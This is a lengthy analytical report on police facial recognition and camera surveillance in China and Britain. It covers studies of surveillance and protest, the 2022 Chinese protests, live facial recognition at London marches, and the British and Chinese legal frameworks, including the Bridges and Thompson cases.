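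The data on unrest also depend on what journalists reported. If police with better technology also became better at keeping trouble out of the news, the data would show less unrest. Only 25 per cent of the recorded events were protests, while 45 per cent were threats, such as to boycott. The economists reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, that Radio Free Asia's counts are very similar, and that the results hold for protests, demands and threats separately. However, the estimate is imprecise. In two of its four versions, it is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the 5 per cent level.

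The study is decent evidence that police facial recognition reduced unrest somewhat in the late 2010s. It cannot show whether this happened because police detained organisers or because people decided to stay at home. The study does not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

### Targeted arrests and public spending

A government that does not know who its most determined opponents are has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by spending on schools and welfare. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance lets a dictator's police identify the radicals, so the government can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

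Xu tested the argument by comparing Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After a county got one, its spending on public security and its arrests of political activists rose, and its provision of public goods fell, relative to other counties.

The study covers digital surveillance as a whole, including police databases and the monitoring of phones and the internet, so it can't show what street cameras contributed. Public goods may also have fallen simply because counties that spent more on police had less left for schools. The rise in arrests is better support for Xu's theory, although counties may have installed the systems when they were already planning a crackdown.

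### The protests of November 2022

Cameras may have kept some people at home, but they did not prevent China's protests of November 2022, the most open challenge to the Communist Party in decades. The protests followed a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi on 24 November that killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that Covid barriers had stopped residents from escaping. Over the next few days thousands protested in cities including Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and Wuhan, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Some chanted "Down with the Communist Party", according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023).

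Officials had stopped a smaller protest that June by using the Covid health codes on people's phones. Customers of several rural banks in Henan could not withdraw their savings and planned to demonstrate in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Officials turned the codes of 1,317 customers red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. After an outcry, the city punished five officials.

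Phones also seem to have been important in tracing the November protesters. Zhang, a man in his twenties, went to the Beijing protest in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket when he thought plain-clothes officers were following him. The police rang him the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, although he had not given them his address. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a reprint of a New York Times report, explains that small boxes with antennas imitate phone masts and record every phone that connects to them. Zhang knew about the facial recognition cameras but had underestimated these boxes.

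Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who gave protesters free advice, told AFP that police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou had "seemingly used very high-tech methods", while those elsewhere appeared to have relied on surveillance footage and facial recognition (Channels TV, 2022). She said Beijing police might have used phone location data or scans of Covid health codes. Some of her callers could not understand why the police had contacted them, because they had only walked past a protest.

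That mistake is to be expected from phone data, which can place someone near a protest but can't show whether they joined in. A camera can show a person holding up a sheet of paper, but a balaclava or the Covid mask most people were still wearing makes the face harder to match. Police could combine the two, using phone data to list people and video to see what each one did. The police have not published their methods, so the evidence comes from what officers told protesters and from a lawyer's inferences. On that evidence, phones probably mattered more than cameras in Beijing, while cameras may have mattered more in smaller cities.

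Most participants seem to have received at most a warning, but the police detained a small number weeks later. Cao Zhixin, an editor, spent 24 hours in custody at the end of November with five friends who had been at the Beijing protest. From 18 December the friends disappeared one by one. Cao recorded a video in case she was next, and the police took her on 24 December, according to Global Voices' *Anti-zero-COVID white paper protesters face forced disappearance in China* (2023). Most of the known detainees were feminists or had feminist friends, so the police may have found people through their social circles as well as through technical records. Radio Free Asia's *Dozens of young people detained over November's 'white paper' protests* cites sources in Beijing who said that at least 40 people were missing after the protest there.

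Such selective arrests fit Xu's theory, but the end of the Covid controls fits it less well. In early December the government dropped most of the controls, a concession to the whole population. It had reasons other than the protests, including the economic cost and an outbreak it could no longer contain. The protests had already faded after police filled the streets around the protest sites with officers and barriers.

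### Identifying rioters in Britain

British police have made their largest searches for faces in a crowd after riots. In August 2011, rioting and looting spread from Tottenham in north London to other English cities. Metropolitan Police officers went through about 200,000 hours of CCTV footage, much of it by eye. The police later said that facial recognition software had identified only one suspect from about 4,000 images. Gary Collins, a constable with an exceptional memory for faces, recognised around 180 suspects.

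Facial recognition software was much better by the summer of 2024, when riots broke out after the murder of three girls in Southport, near Liverpool, and false rumours that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Police used it to compare images of rioters with custody photographs, and they also had body-worn video, tips from the public and films that rioters had posted. They had made almost 1,300 arrests by the end of August, but there seems to be no published figure for how many began with a software match.

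Ministers hoped that fast arrests would deter further violence. On 7 August 2024 the police prepared for trouble at dozens of places, but little happened. By then courts had begun sending rioters to prison, thousands of officers were on duty, and large crowds of anti-racist demonstrators had turned out, so cameras were at most one of several reasons for the calm.

Police could use the facial recognition software that helps them find arson and assault suspects, which is ordinary detective work, on footage of a peaceful march. Marchers whose custody photographs are in the database are more likely to appear in the results, and they may include people whom police arrested years ago and never charged.

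### Live facial recognition at a London march

In September 2025 more than 110,000 people joined "Unite the Kingdom", an anti-immigration march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. The Met did not use LFR at the march, although it had at the Notting Hill Carnival a few weeks earlier. Its commissioner said there was no "intelligence basis" for using it, according to Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally*. Some marchers attacked police officers, and more than 50 suspects were still unidentified the following May.

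The Met changed its approach for the next march, on 16 May 2026. In the Metropolitan Police's *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*, Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman said the force had intelligence that some of those attending were likely to threaten public safety. The force planned to put LFR cameras in Camden, where many marchers were likely to pass, but not on the route or at the assembly and rally points. The cameras were at Euston and King's Cross stations, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026).

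South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff in 2018. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) describes a later deployment in London as the first in a protest setting, but it was only the first at a London protest.

The Metropolitan Police log lists one facial recognition deployment that day, at King's Cross. The cameras scanned about 13,111 faces in just under four and a half hours and produced three alerts, all of which led to arrests. The log can't show how many of those faces belonged to marchers, because King's Cross is one of London's busiest stations. By early evening, police had made 43 arrests at the march and a rival pro-Palestinian demonstration.

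The Met had said the watchlist for the march would be based on intelligence, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026), but it had 17,314 images, almost as many as the 17,550 on the list used to scan shoppers in Croydon the day before. Officers may have added some names specifically for the march, but most of the list was probably people they would have looked for on any other day.

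The cameras could also do little to identify the 50 unknown suspects from September. The Met compiles its watchlists mainly from custody photographs, and CCTV images are not accurate enough to use, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The operation was therefore better at finding people wanted for other reasons than at finding those who had attacked officers at the previous march.

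The log runs to early September and lists no other operation that was clearly for a protest. Its other event deployments were at the carnival, a football match and two sites in Haringey, near Tottenham Hotspur's stadium.

### Whether to ban it at protests

Liberty wants the law to ban facial recognition at protests, arguing that people should be able to demonstrate without the police checking who they are. It also signed a joint letter asking Nottinghamshire Police to halt their planned introduction of live facial recognition (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). The police want to keep the technology available for events where they expect violence. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on facial recognition, told The Star that the comparison of two templates was "very, very fleeting" and that the system then destroyed the passer-by's template.

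Deletion prevents police from using the LFR system to compile a register of everyone who attended a march, but marchers have to trust the police to delete the data. Ordinary cameras in the station also keep recording, and police can search that footage later. A ban limited to live use would still allow such searches, so anyone worried about a police visit the following month would gain little from either the ban or the promise of deletion.

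The police also point out that the cameras were not on the route, but someone coming from the north by train would have had to pass them or find another way into London. With a general watchlist, police may arrest a man on his way to a peaceful march because he missed a court date over a theft. Many people would call that good policing, but it gives anyone on the list a reason to avoid demonstrations, whatever their politics.

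The best argument against a complete ban is that police sometimes have specific intelligence that a violent person is coming. That would justify a short list of named people but hardly requires one with 17,000 images. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, has not gone as far as Liberty. According to Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR*, he warned before the march that mistakes could infringe freedom of association and lead to court cases against the police, and he asked for a legal framework explaining how forces should protect the rights involved.

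### What people say and what they do

Most evidence of a chilling effect comes from asking people what they would do. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, 38 per cent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using LFR. They may still go if a friend invites them or the cause matters enough to them. Opinion polls are even weaker evidence of how people behave. Jaffer (2026) reports in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that most Londoners had concerns about LFR in 2026, but people can dislike cameras without changing their daily routines.

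Evidence of what people actually do is rarer, and it often shows them hiding their identity rather than staying away. In January 2019 a man in Romford, east London, covered his face as he approached a live facial recognition van. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. Demonstrators in the 2019 Hong Kong protests clearly feared identification but still came out in huge numbers. They wore masks, shone lasers at cameras and paid cash for train tickets so that their travel cards would not record the journey.

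Masks are a less reliable defence where police can order people to remove them, as they could at the London march in May 2026. Someone who would have gone masked may then stay away.

Cameras can also encourage good behaviour. In a Dutch experiment by Thomas van Rompay and colleagues (2009), participants were more helpful when there was a security camera in the room, but only if they cared a lot about other people's approval. This supports the idea that a camera can influence people without anyone giving orders, at least for a few minutes in a laboratory.

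Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules by leading them to watch themselves and each other. They argue that this effect fades as people get used to surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk of breaking a rule.

Political activity may be different, because the penalty can be much worse than a fine. In later work, Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human agents, using an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin. Both kinds deter political participation, according to an announcement of a talk on the research in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because it is less intrusive. This is stronger evidence than a single opinion poll, but it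 again concerns digital surveillance in general, not street cameras alone.

### Why the chilling effect is hard to measure

It is hard to measure how many people surveillance deters from protesting, because those who stay away leave no record of having considered going. Online, page views can sometimes reveal a similar effect. Using Wikipedia's counts, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. For streets, the nearest equivalent is probably the pedestrian counters that many British town centres already have. Researchers could use them to check whether fewer people pass when an LFR van is there, but no such study seems to have been published.

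The effects of surveillance are harder to study at protests than in shopping streets, because attendance depends on the news, the weather and the speakers, and organisers and police often disagree about the size of the crowd. In May 2026 the Met announced the cameras together with 4,000 officers, strict conditions on both marches and powers to remove face coverings. If fewer people than expected had come, researchers could not have determined which of these measures kept them away.

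Cameras may also encourage some people to go out. Harman said that many Jewish and Muslim Londoners avoided the city centre on protest days because they feared the crowds. If tighter policing reassures some of them and discourages some marchers, the total number of people on the streets could stay the same even though both groups have changed their behaviour.

A better test could in principle compare attendance across a long series of similar protests. Pro-Palestinian groups, for example, held more than 33 large marches in London between October 2023 and May 2026. If the Met announced LFR at some of these marches and not others, a repeated drop in attendance at the marches with LFR would be hard to attribute to other causes. But the police would have to choose the dates at random, not according to where they expected trouble, and the experiment itself might discourage people from exercising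 their right to protest.

The effect of cameras on protest is difficult to measure in China because there are hardly any places without them to use for comparison, and the authorities do not publish reliable attendance figures for protests. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked more than 2,000 people in two experiments how acceptable they found different forms of digital control, including street cameras. Such answers are hard to interpret, because respondents who say that cameras are fine may mean it or may suspect that the survey is another way of watching them.

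## British law on cameras and facial recognition

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on general powers to prevent and detect crime, which judges developed long before street cameras existed. Human rights, data protection and equality law limit how they use those powers, as do a camera code and each force's own policies. In November 2026 the Home Office called these rules "a vast patchwork system" and promised a specific statute. For now, the most detailed rules on live facial recognition (LFR) in London are the Met's own.

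### The sources of law

The table lists the main sources roughly in order of force.

| Source | Main requirement | Who must follow it | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, through the Human Rights Act 1998 | Interfere with private life, expression or assembly only with legal authority and good reason | Public bodies | A court can quash a decision or policy and award damages |
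| Data Protection Act 2018 and related rules | Use personal data fairly, securely and only as far as necessary | Public bodies, companies and some householders | The regulator can fine them or order them to stop, and individuals can sue |
| Equality Act 2010 | Do not discriminate; public bodies must also consider how their policies affect different groups | Public bodies and businesses | A court can rule the conduct unlawful |
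| Common-law police powers | Take only reasonable steps to prevent and detect crime | Police | A court can rule that officers acted without authority |
| Camera code under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 | Take the code into account | Councils and police in England and Wales | No penalty, but a court may consider the failure |
| Police policies | Follow the force's own published rules | The force that wrote them | A court can hold the force to them unless it had good reason to depart from them |

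Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, Article 10 freedom of expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly. All three allow exceptions for purposes such as public safety and preventing crime. If an Act of Parliament breaches these rights, British courts can only declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to decide whether to change it. But they can quash a police chief's policy, so the Met's rules on LFR are easier to challenge now than they would be if Parliament had put them in an Act.

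Data protection law treats a face template as sensitive when police use it to identify someone. Police may generally create one only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement, and they must assess the risks in advance. The regulator, the ICO, can order a force to change its practices, as it did in 2018 over a Met database of suspected gang members. It seems to have relied on advice for LFR. The ICO (2026) cites its continuing guidance to police and a 2019 legal opinion that followed its investigation of the trials in London and south Wales. It has been tougher on Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of facial images from the internet, and issued an enforcement notice against it in 2022. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it, and the case was still in court in 2025.

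Data protection law exempts a household camera that films only the owner's property, but not one that also films the pavement. In 2021 a county court judge in Oxford ruled against a man whose doorbell and other cameras could record his neighbour's conversations.

Common-law powers let police take photographs in the street, run CCTV and read number plates without a special Act. Police need a statutory power for physically intrusive steps, such as taking fingerprints or entering a home. In 2019 the High Court held that they did not need one for live facial recognition (LFR), and the judges in the 2026 case against the Met, Holgate and Farbey, record that nobody has contested this since. Police were therefore able to introduce LFR without a vote in Parliament. Councils, by contrast, have had an explicit statutory power to run CCTV since 1994.

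### The camera code and police photographs

The Home Office first issued the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice in 2013. It contains twelve principles. For example, every system should have a specified purpose, and its operators should review it regularly and publish a contact for complaints.

The Protection of Freedoms Act requires councils, police forces and elected police commissioners in England and Wales to "have regard to" the surveillance camera code. Shops, railway companies and householders can adopt it voluntarily. Most British cameras are private, so this duty does not apply to them.

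A body required to have regard to a code must consider it but can depart from it for a good reason. Ignoring the code is not an offence and does not in itself give anyone a right to sue, although a court may consider the failure in another claim. In 2026 a minister told Parliament that forces using LFR "must also comply" with the code, national police guidance and their own policies, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That wording makes the duty sound stricter than it is. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, promotes the code but has no power to punish anyone who ignores it.

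The 2012 Act also requires police to delete the DNA profiles and fingerprints of most people without a conviction, but it has no such rule for photographs. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner pointed out that Webster's functions under the Act do not cover police images either. In 2012 the High Court held that the Met's policy of keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. Since 2017 unconvicted people have been able to ask forces to delete their photographs, but forces do not have to delete them automatically. Police run retrospective searches, their most common use of facial recognition, against these photographs.

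### How a human rights claim works

Suppose the woman whose purse the thief stole claims that the police breached Article 8 when their LFR van scanned her face. A court would first ask whether they had interfered with her private life. A camera that only films the street generally does not, but a council can do so by passing the footage on. Brentwood council in Essex did this when it gave the media pictures of Geoffrey Peck taken shortly after he had tried to kill himself, and he won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2003. LFR counts as an interference even when there is no match, because the software extracts unique data from the woman's face, if only for a moment.

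The court would next ask whether the rules behind the operation had the "quality of law". The rules must be public and understandable, let people foresee in general terms how officers will use the power, and include safeguards against arbitrary decisions. They can be in a published policy instead of a statute. The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be. In 2010, in *Gillan v United Kingdom*, the European court found that a power to stop and search people under terrorism law failed this test because officers could use it on a hunch.

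The police would also need a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, which Article 8 lists. The court would then consider whether the operation was necessary, including whether it could help achieve the aim and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Finally, it would decide whether the operation was proportionate by weighing its benefits against its effect on people's rights. Claims under Articles 10 and 11 follow the same steps.

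A surveillance power can pass the quality-of-law test and fail the proportionality test, or the reverse. An Act that required the police to scan every face on every street might pass the quality-of-law test, because officers would have no discretion to abuse, and still be disproportionate. A power to scan a single street whenever an officer chose could fail the quality-of-law test, however few people it affected.

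### The Bridges case

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest, the Law Gazette reported. The protest took place outside the Cardiff arms fair in 2018. He lost his legal challenge in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

| Ground | Result | Main reason |
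|---|---|---|
| Quality of law | Won | Officers had too much choice over whom to look for and where |
| Proportionality | Lost | The effect on Bridges was negligible |
| Data protection impact assessment | Won | The force had wrongly assumed that its rules satisfied Article 8 |
| Policy document under the Data Protection Act 2018 | Lost | The Act was not in force when the police used the cameras |
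| Equality duty | Won | The force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex |

The judges called the two gaps in the rules the "who question" and the "where question". The force's watchlist categories included anyone it wanted intelligence about, and it had no criteria for where to put the cameras. The judges left it to the police to fill these gaps. Bridges's lawyers had proposed four restrictions on watchlists and locations, such as allowing LFR only where police had reason to think the people they wanted might be there. Neither court thought the law required any of them.

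The more intrusive LFR was, the more precise the rules had to be. The judges found it more intrusive than keeping photographs and notes about people, but less intrusive than keeping their fingerprints and DNA. They considered it "crucial" that the system deleted the data of unmatched people almost instantly.

The court held that the equality duty required the force to find out whether the software treated groups differently, even though the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. It did not find that the software was biased. Mansfield's tests later gave police some of the missing evidence.

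The proportionality ruling may matter most in the long run. The judges said that a negligible effect on one person did not become more serious because the police had scanned many others. By that reasoning, the police need no stronger justification to scan the 4.2 million faces that Big Brother Watch counted in London in 2025 than to scan a few thousand.

After the ruling, the Home Office revised the camera code, and in 2022 the College of Policing issued national guidance on live facial recognition. Forces still write their own policies.

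### From a mistaken stop to a test of policy

The next major case began in February 2024, when officers mistakenly stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. They kept him for more than 20 minutes and checked him for scars and tattoos, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. He and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, sued the Met that May.

The High Court never decided whether the stop was lawful. The Met replaced its LFR policy in September 2024 and later settled Thompson's original claim, so he and Carlo challenged the new policy instead. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the policy change. According to the judgment, the Met had decided to review its policy two months before the claim began, though it later told the claimants' lawyers that parts of the old policy were unclear and could look more permissive than it intended.

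The new policy permits three uses: hotspots, protective security and specific intelligence. The hearing in January 2026 was mostly about hotspots, particularly crime hotspots.

### The hexagon map

To identify crime hotspots, the Met divides its map of London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. Each covers about ten hectares, so it takes about 15,000 to cover the force's territory. The grid has been fixed since September 2024, so an officer cannot move a hexagon to include a particular street.

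The Met scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused, and the number of days on which they occurred. It adjusts the result for crime in neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local command area, so a quarter of even the safest area will qualify. Police may put the cameras in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres.

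The two sides disagreed about how much of London this covers. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for Thompson and Carlo, estimated that 47 per cent of the force's territory could be hotspots and that access routes brought the total to 85 per cent. The Met said that hotspots covered 25 per cent. The two rankings may explain part of the difference. If none of the hexagons with the most crime were also among those where crime was rising fastest, half of London would qualify.

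The Met then excluded places where it could not put a camera, such as rivers and private buildings, which reduced its figure to 7.6 per cent. Utley looked only at roads and paths and got 62 per cent. These figures seem to measure different things, since the Met's is a share of all land and Utley's is a share of roads and paths.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area did not show whether officers' decisions were arbitrary. If the Met had chosen the top tenth instead of the top quarter, LFR would cover less of London, but the rule would be no clearer. This reasoning is sound on quality of law, although the figures could matter a good deal in a claim about proportionality.

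### Why the policy passed

On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim. Thompson and Carlo's lawyers had argued that police could set up cameras in almost any busy place and hope that someone on the list walked past. The judges replied that the number of passers-by was not a criterion. The Westfield shopping centre in west London and Thornton Heath in the south were both crime hotspots, though about 97 faces a minute had passed the cameras at Westfield and only nine at Thornton Heath. Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern gallery are busy but did not qualify.

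The lawyers also objected that police could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", a phrase that might cover almost anything. The judges took it to mean the Met's collective knowledge of where crime was high or rising, and distinguished this from the individual officer's hunch in *Gillan*.

Another objection was that someone who lives and offends in south-west London can be on a watchlist used in the north-east. The Met accepted that some of its watchlist categories have no link to the cameras' location. The judges answered that if police were already scanning a crowd, adding names to the list caused no more intrusion for everyone else. That is not quite right, because a longer list produces more false alerts, although these are rare at the Met's current threshold.

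The judges also relied on the policy's proportionality rules. Before each operation, a senior Met officer, rather than someone independent of the force, must consider its effect on people's rights and refuse permission if a less intrusive method would work. Officers must treat places such as hospitals, schools, polling stations and places of worship as especially sensitive, and consider whether cameras might deter people from joining a protest. The policy also makes an operation harder to justify as it affects more people, giving more weight to the number affected than the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*.

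The policy is far more specific than the South Wales rules of 2018, and the decision follows from *Bridges*. The decision shows that a police force can meet the quality-of-law test with rules it wrote itself and can change without Parliament's approval.

### What the court was not asked

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live facial recognition was disproportionate. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, therefore calls their challenge narrow and discusses the significant questions it left open.

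A court judging proportionality might start with figures that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality regulator, gave the judges. In 130 operations between September 2024 and May 2025, the Met scanned about 1.7 million faces, or 13,100 per operation. The cameras identified an average of roughly nine people per operation, or 0.06 per cent of a watchlist of about 15,500. The court would have to decide whether finding those nine justified scanning about 13,000 others, and the answer could depend on what the nine had done. *Bridges* suggests that the police would probably defeat a claim by an ordinary passer-by.

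A protester might have a stronger case. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found breaches of Articles 8 and 10 after Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had demonstrated peacefully on the metro. British courts must take its rulings into account. The Equality and Human Rights Commission thinks police should need a stronger justification for using live facial recognition at protests, but Holgate and Farbey said this was outside the question before them.

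The claimants also did not bring a challenge under the Equality Act. Their barrister suggested that police might use LFR disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges found the point "no more than faintly asserted". A Met witness said that Mansfield's test had found no significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and nobody disputed it. Nobody referred the judges to the text of the report, which shows that whether such differences appear depends on the threshold. At the Met's current setting, seeing the text would probably not have changed the result, but the court did not examine the evidence on bias in detail.

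The judges also did not rule on how officers apply the policy. The Met's records included watchlists of exactly the same size for different places, which suggested that it was reusing them. If so, it may not have been matching its lists to local crime as closely as the policy implies. The judges said they could reach no conclusion because the claimants had not made this part of their case. They also declined to speculate about what might follow from permanent cameras like those in Croydon.

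Thompson planned an appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it on the day of the judgment. No decision on permission to appeal seems to have been reported by early December 2026, so the ruling stands.

### The government's plans

The government had meanwhile decided that the existing law needed replacing. A minister called it "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand" in a letter to a parliamentary committee. *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, says the law gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. Both criticisms are compatible with the High Court's decision, because lawful rules can still be hard to follow.

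The Home Office consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026. It received 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). On 4 November 2026 it announced plans with four main parts:

- a specific law requiring police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and led by intelligence
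- an independent oversight body that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology
- rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race
- a statutory code for police, and a separate one for businesses that use facial recognition against crime

The framework would also cover other public bodies, and the new regulator would take over and extend the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

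The intelligence requirement could turn out to be strict or nearly meaningless. The Home Office says it means using LFR only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". With more than 15,000 images on a watchlist, officers could believe that of almost any busy street in London. If the statute instead required evidence that particular people were likely to be there, it would go further than the courts did in *Bridges*, and many hotspot operations might have to stop.

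The injunction power would be new for a specialist camera regulator, but the ICO can already order a force to stop using personal data unlawfully. The new body's effectiveness will depend largely on whether it can inspect forces and how readily it goes to court.

None of this is law yet. The plans are meant for the Police Reform Bill. In July, Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* described the bill as already introduced, but on 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to lay it before Parliament. There seems to be no report of its publication since.

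The plans do not cover Scotland or Northern Ireland. Scotland's commissioner can already order the police to comply with the Scottish code on images, and can go to court if they refuse.

### The Commissioner and the campaigners

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans. He had asked for "a meaningful regulatory regime" in his reply to the consultation. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the promise of compliance powers. He also wanted Parliament to be able to add new technologies later, as facial recognition spreads to drones, body-worn cameras and existing CCTV.

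Webster's reservations were mostly about missing detail. The government had not explained how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, or which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. The placement of safeguards matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. He also asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise, and how it would enforce the rules against businesses.

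Campaigners want stricter limits. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls for a fixed list of permitted purposes and for someone outside the police to authorise each use. That would address the main weakness of the Met's policy, but it would also slow operations, and police would presumably want an exception for emergencies. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes further and argues for prohibiting most uses. Both organisations responded before the November plans came out, but the announcement does not commit the government to outside authorisation or a ban.

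There is more agreement that the law should reach beyond the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted it to cover councils, the tax authority and the benefits department when they enforce the law. Page argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that police and private operators should have to meet consistent standards. The government has broadly accepted JUSTICE's proposal, but its separate code for businesses could still be looser than the police one. At present, the main remedies for someone wrongly added to a shop's watchlist are a complaint to the ICO or a claim under data protection law.

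Big Brother Watch welcomed the promise of legislation but objected that the government was also planning a five-fold increase in the technology. New vans can be on the street long before Parliament passes an Act and the Home Office writes a code. Until then, police will continue to use the vans under existing law and their own policies.

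## Chinese law on cameras and facial recognition

China has a national privacy law, a regulation on cameras in public places and rules on facial recognition. All three date from 2021 or later, and on paper they cover the police as well as businesses. Chinese courts have ruled against a wildlife park and a property company over their use of people's faces, but no one seems to have won a claim against police surveillance. These laws apply only on the mainland, and Hong Kong has its own.

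### The Personal Information Protection Law

The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. It applies to any "handler", meaning anyone who decides why and how to use personal information (Creemers and Webster, 2021, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*). A handler needs the person's consent or one of six other grounds, such as a contract, an emergency or a statutory duty. Faces count as sensitive information, so a handler must have a specific purpose and a real need for them. If the handler relies on consent, it must ask for it separately.

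Article 26 requires anyone who installs cameras or identification equipment in a public place to do so to maintain public security and to put up prominent signs. They may not use the images for anything else unless the person filmed separately agrees, so a shop can't lawfully use its security cameras to study its customers' habits without their separate consent. But the legal scholars Lee and Zhou (2025) point out in *FRT [Facial Recognition Technology] Regulation in China* that Article 26 also gives the authorities a legal basis for the cameras they already have.

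The English versions differ on how strict this test is. Creemers and Webster's translation allows cameras "as required to safeguard public security", while the National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows them "only when it is necessary", which is closer to the Chinese. The difference has little practical effect, though, because the law does not define public security. In the years before the law passed, Chinese authorities used facial recognition against people who wore pyjamas in public and people who took too much toilet paper from public lavatories.

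A separate part of the law covers state bodies, including the police. They must stay within their legal powers and use no more information than their duties require, but they do not need consent to use that information. They must normally tell people what they are doing, unless a law or regulation requires secrecy or telling them would impede the work. Police need such an exception to follow a suspect on camera without warning them, but this one is broad enough to cover almost any police watchlist. It also limits people's right to see their own records.

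An earlier draft of the law would have barred state bodies from passing personal information to anyone else, including other state bodies, without consent or legal authorisation, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley. The final law's provisions on state bodies omit this restriction, although its general rules on sharing remain. The omission matters because Chinese police want to combine video with residence, travel and health records, most of which other departments hold.

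### Where cameras may go

The *Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, contains the most detailed rules on cameras. The regulation, which took effect on 1 April 2025, divides places by who may install cameras there.

| Place | Who may install cameras |
|---|---|
| Main roads, bridges, tunnels, squares and the surroundings of specially protected sites | Local governments, which must plan and pay for them |
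| Shopping centres, schools, hospitals, parks, tourist sites, stations, trains, buses and motorway service areas | The operator, which must install them where public security is at stake |
| Other public places | Only someone responsible for security there, and only if public security requires it |
| Hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets, baths, changing rooms and anywhere else a camera could spy on people's privacy | Nobody |

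The operator of a shopping centre has a legal duty to install cameras, and government departments advise on where to put them. A pharmacy on an ordinary street probably comes under "other public places", so its owner may install a camera but does not have to. A household may install one on private property if the camera does not infringe other people's rights.

Governments and operators in the first two groups must register their systems with the county police within 30 days of switching them on, giving the location, the number and type of cameras, and how long they keep footage. Pharmacies and others in the third group do not have to register. Beijing's police gave operators of existing systems until 1 July 2025, and let organisations register through a national website, or on paper if their work was sensitive. The police should therefore have the kind of map that officers in Cheshire had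 to compile by visiting businesses. The register could also show how many cameras China has in the places it covers, but the authorities do not seem to have published a total.

### Footage and penalties

Operators of registered systems must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete any that has served its purpose. There is no fixed maximum, so police who say they still need a recording can keep it.

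State bodies may view and copy footage to enforce the law or deal with emergencies if they follow legal procedures and take no more than they need. The regulation does not require a court's permission. People may also view relevant recordings to protect their life, health or property, so a theft victim could ask to see footage of the theft. The operator has to agree, and the viewer may not unlawfully publish the footage. Operators must record who looked at footage and why, which could help investigators trace a leak.

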